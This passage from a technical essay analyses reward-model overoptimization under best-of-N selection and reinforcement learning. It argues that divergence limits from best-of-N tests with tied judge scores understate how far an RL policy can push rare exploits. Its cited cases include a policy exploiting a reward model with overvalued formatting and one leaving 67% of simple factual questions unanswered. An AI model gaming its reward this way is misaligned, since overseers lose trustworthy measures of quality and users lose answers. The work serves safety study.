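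Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the start of the decline to the amount of preference data behind the reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, since optimizing past that point mostly exploits errors. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true reward fitted the predicted curve with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the data for that model don't clearly favor the square root.

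Aouad and colleagues still use the continuous-score formula to measure pressure, which suits their real-valued rewards. Their theory also shows that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K can improve on the average by at most σ√(2K). For the five-level judge, this limit is 1.79σ at any N, and the actual gain is at most 1.40σ, the average of the top fifth of a normal distribution. By comparison, selecting from 8,192 candidates with an error-free continuous judge would gain about 3.8σ.

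*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the value of N beyond which true reward falls while the judge's score and the divergence continue to rise. The paper assumes that no two responses share a score. With ties, the score and the divergence keep rising, but soon by negligible amounts, and true reward settles at the average quality of top-scoring responses. True reward can still fall before it settles if responses scored 5 are worse on average than those scored 4, but not afterwards.

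They also state a theorem that the true reward under best-of-N selection either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Let the true reward be 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.99 and for ranks above 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.49 at N = 1, 0.90 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true quality first rises and then falls as the judge's score increases. That is perhaps the typical case, but a judge with several rare top levels could well depart from it, because each level in turn supplies most of the selected responses as N grows.

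When the judge is unreliable, one can also soften the selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* finds that soft best-of-N selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor. Random tie-breaking also softens selection, but only among responses with the same score, and the user can't adjust the amount of softening.

### Carrying a limit from one method to another

Beirami and colleagues conclude that published curves of reward against divergence are "conservative" when the divergence is calculated with the formula. The true curve is never worse, since selection achieved the same reward with no more divergence than the plot shows. This is correct for reward per nat. Best-of-64 selection with the five-level judge reaches its 90% win rate at 1.61 nats, which is better than the 3.17 given by the formula. The formula is also safe for certifying that a deployed selector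 stays within some distance of the original model, a use that Beirami and colleagues mention.

The error has the opposite effect when a test result is used as a limit for something else. Suppose a team runs best-of-64 selection with the five-level judge, finds no harmful behavior, and records the formula's 3.17 nats as a safe distance, although the test only reached 1.61 nats. If the team then trains the model by reinforcement learning and stops when the measured divergence reaches 3.17 nats, the new policy may be almost twice as far from the original as the policy it tested. A divergence of 1.61 nats is enough to limit a policy to a fifth of the original model's responses, and 3.17 nats is enough to limit it to about a 24th.

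The exploit from the earlier example shows what this permits. Raising its rate from 0.1% to some higher rate r requires a divergence of at least

r log(r/0.001) + (1−r) log((1−r)/0.999),

and a policy that changes nothing else needs no more than that.

| Policy | Highest rate of the exploit |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64, five levels, random ties (1.61 nats) | 0.5% |
| Best-of-64, continuous scores (3.17 nats) | 6.2% |
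| Any policy within 1.61 nats | 32% |
| Any policy within 3.17 nats | 56% |

Correcting the limit to 1.61 nats therefore removes only part of the danger. Best-of-N selection can't make any response more than N times as likely, and random tie-breaking tightens that cap to 1/p. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so it can use its whole KL limit to make one rare behavior much more likely. A KL limit tested on best-of-N selection would therefore transfer poorly to reinforcement learning even if every judge gave continuous scores.

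These are worst cases, and typical training runs may be milder. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N selection for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization, so at equal divergence a trained policy had usually exploited the reward model less. Part of its divergence presumably went into changes that didn't affect the reward model's score. A team that carries over the wrong number therefore has some margin for error, but the size of that margin depends on the training setup, and the team won't know it in advance.

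Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning is better than best-of-N selection at exploiting a reward model from the policy's own model family, and didn't find that it was. They compared the two methods at a divergence of 4 nats, which they calculated from the formula for best-of-N and measured for reinforcement learning. The comparison was fair because their reward models gave real-valued scores. With the five-level judge, the formula would still give 4 nats at about N = 147, but they would have been comparing a reinforcement learning policy at 4 nats with a best-of-N policy at 1.61.

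Over full training runs, though, the methods produced different kinds of behavior. In one setup, reinforcement learning added formatting that the reward model overvalued, and by the end this accounted for 35% of the unearned reward. Best-of-N selection with the same models showed no such effect. In another setup, the share of simple factual questions that the model left unanswered rose from 10% to 67%, because the reward model gave high scores to advice on how to look things up. The training runs reached much larger divergences, but that shift alone requires only 0.94 nats, which is well within either limit the team in the example might set.

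The same mistake can happen without reinforcement learning. A team that has tested best-of-64 selection with whole-number scores may switch to the judge's expected scores to eliminate ties. N is still 64 and the formula still gives 3.17 nats, but the exact divergence has doubled and the largest density ratio has risen from 5 to 64. An exploit that ranks first under the new scores now reaches the user in 6.2% of cases, up from 0.5%.
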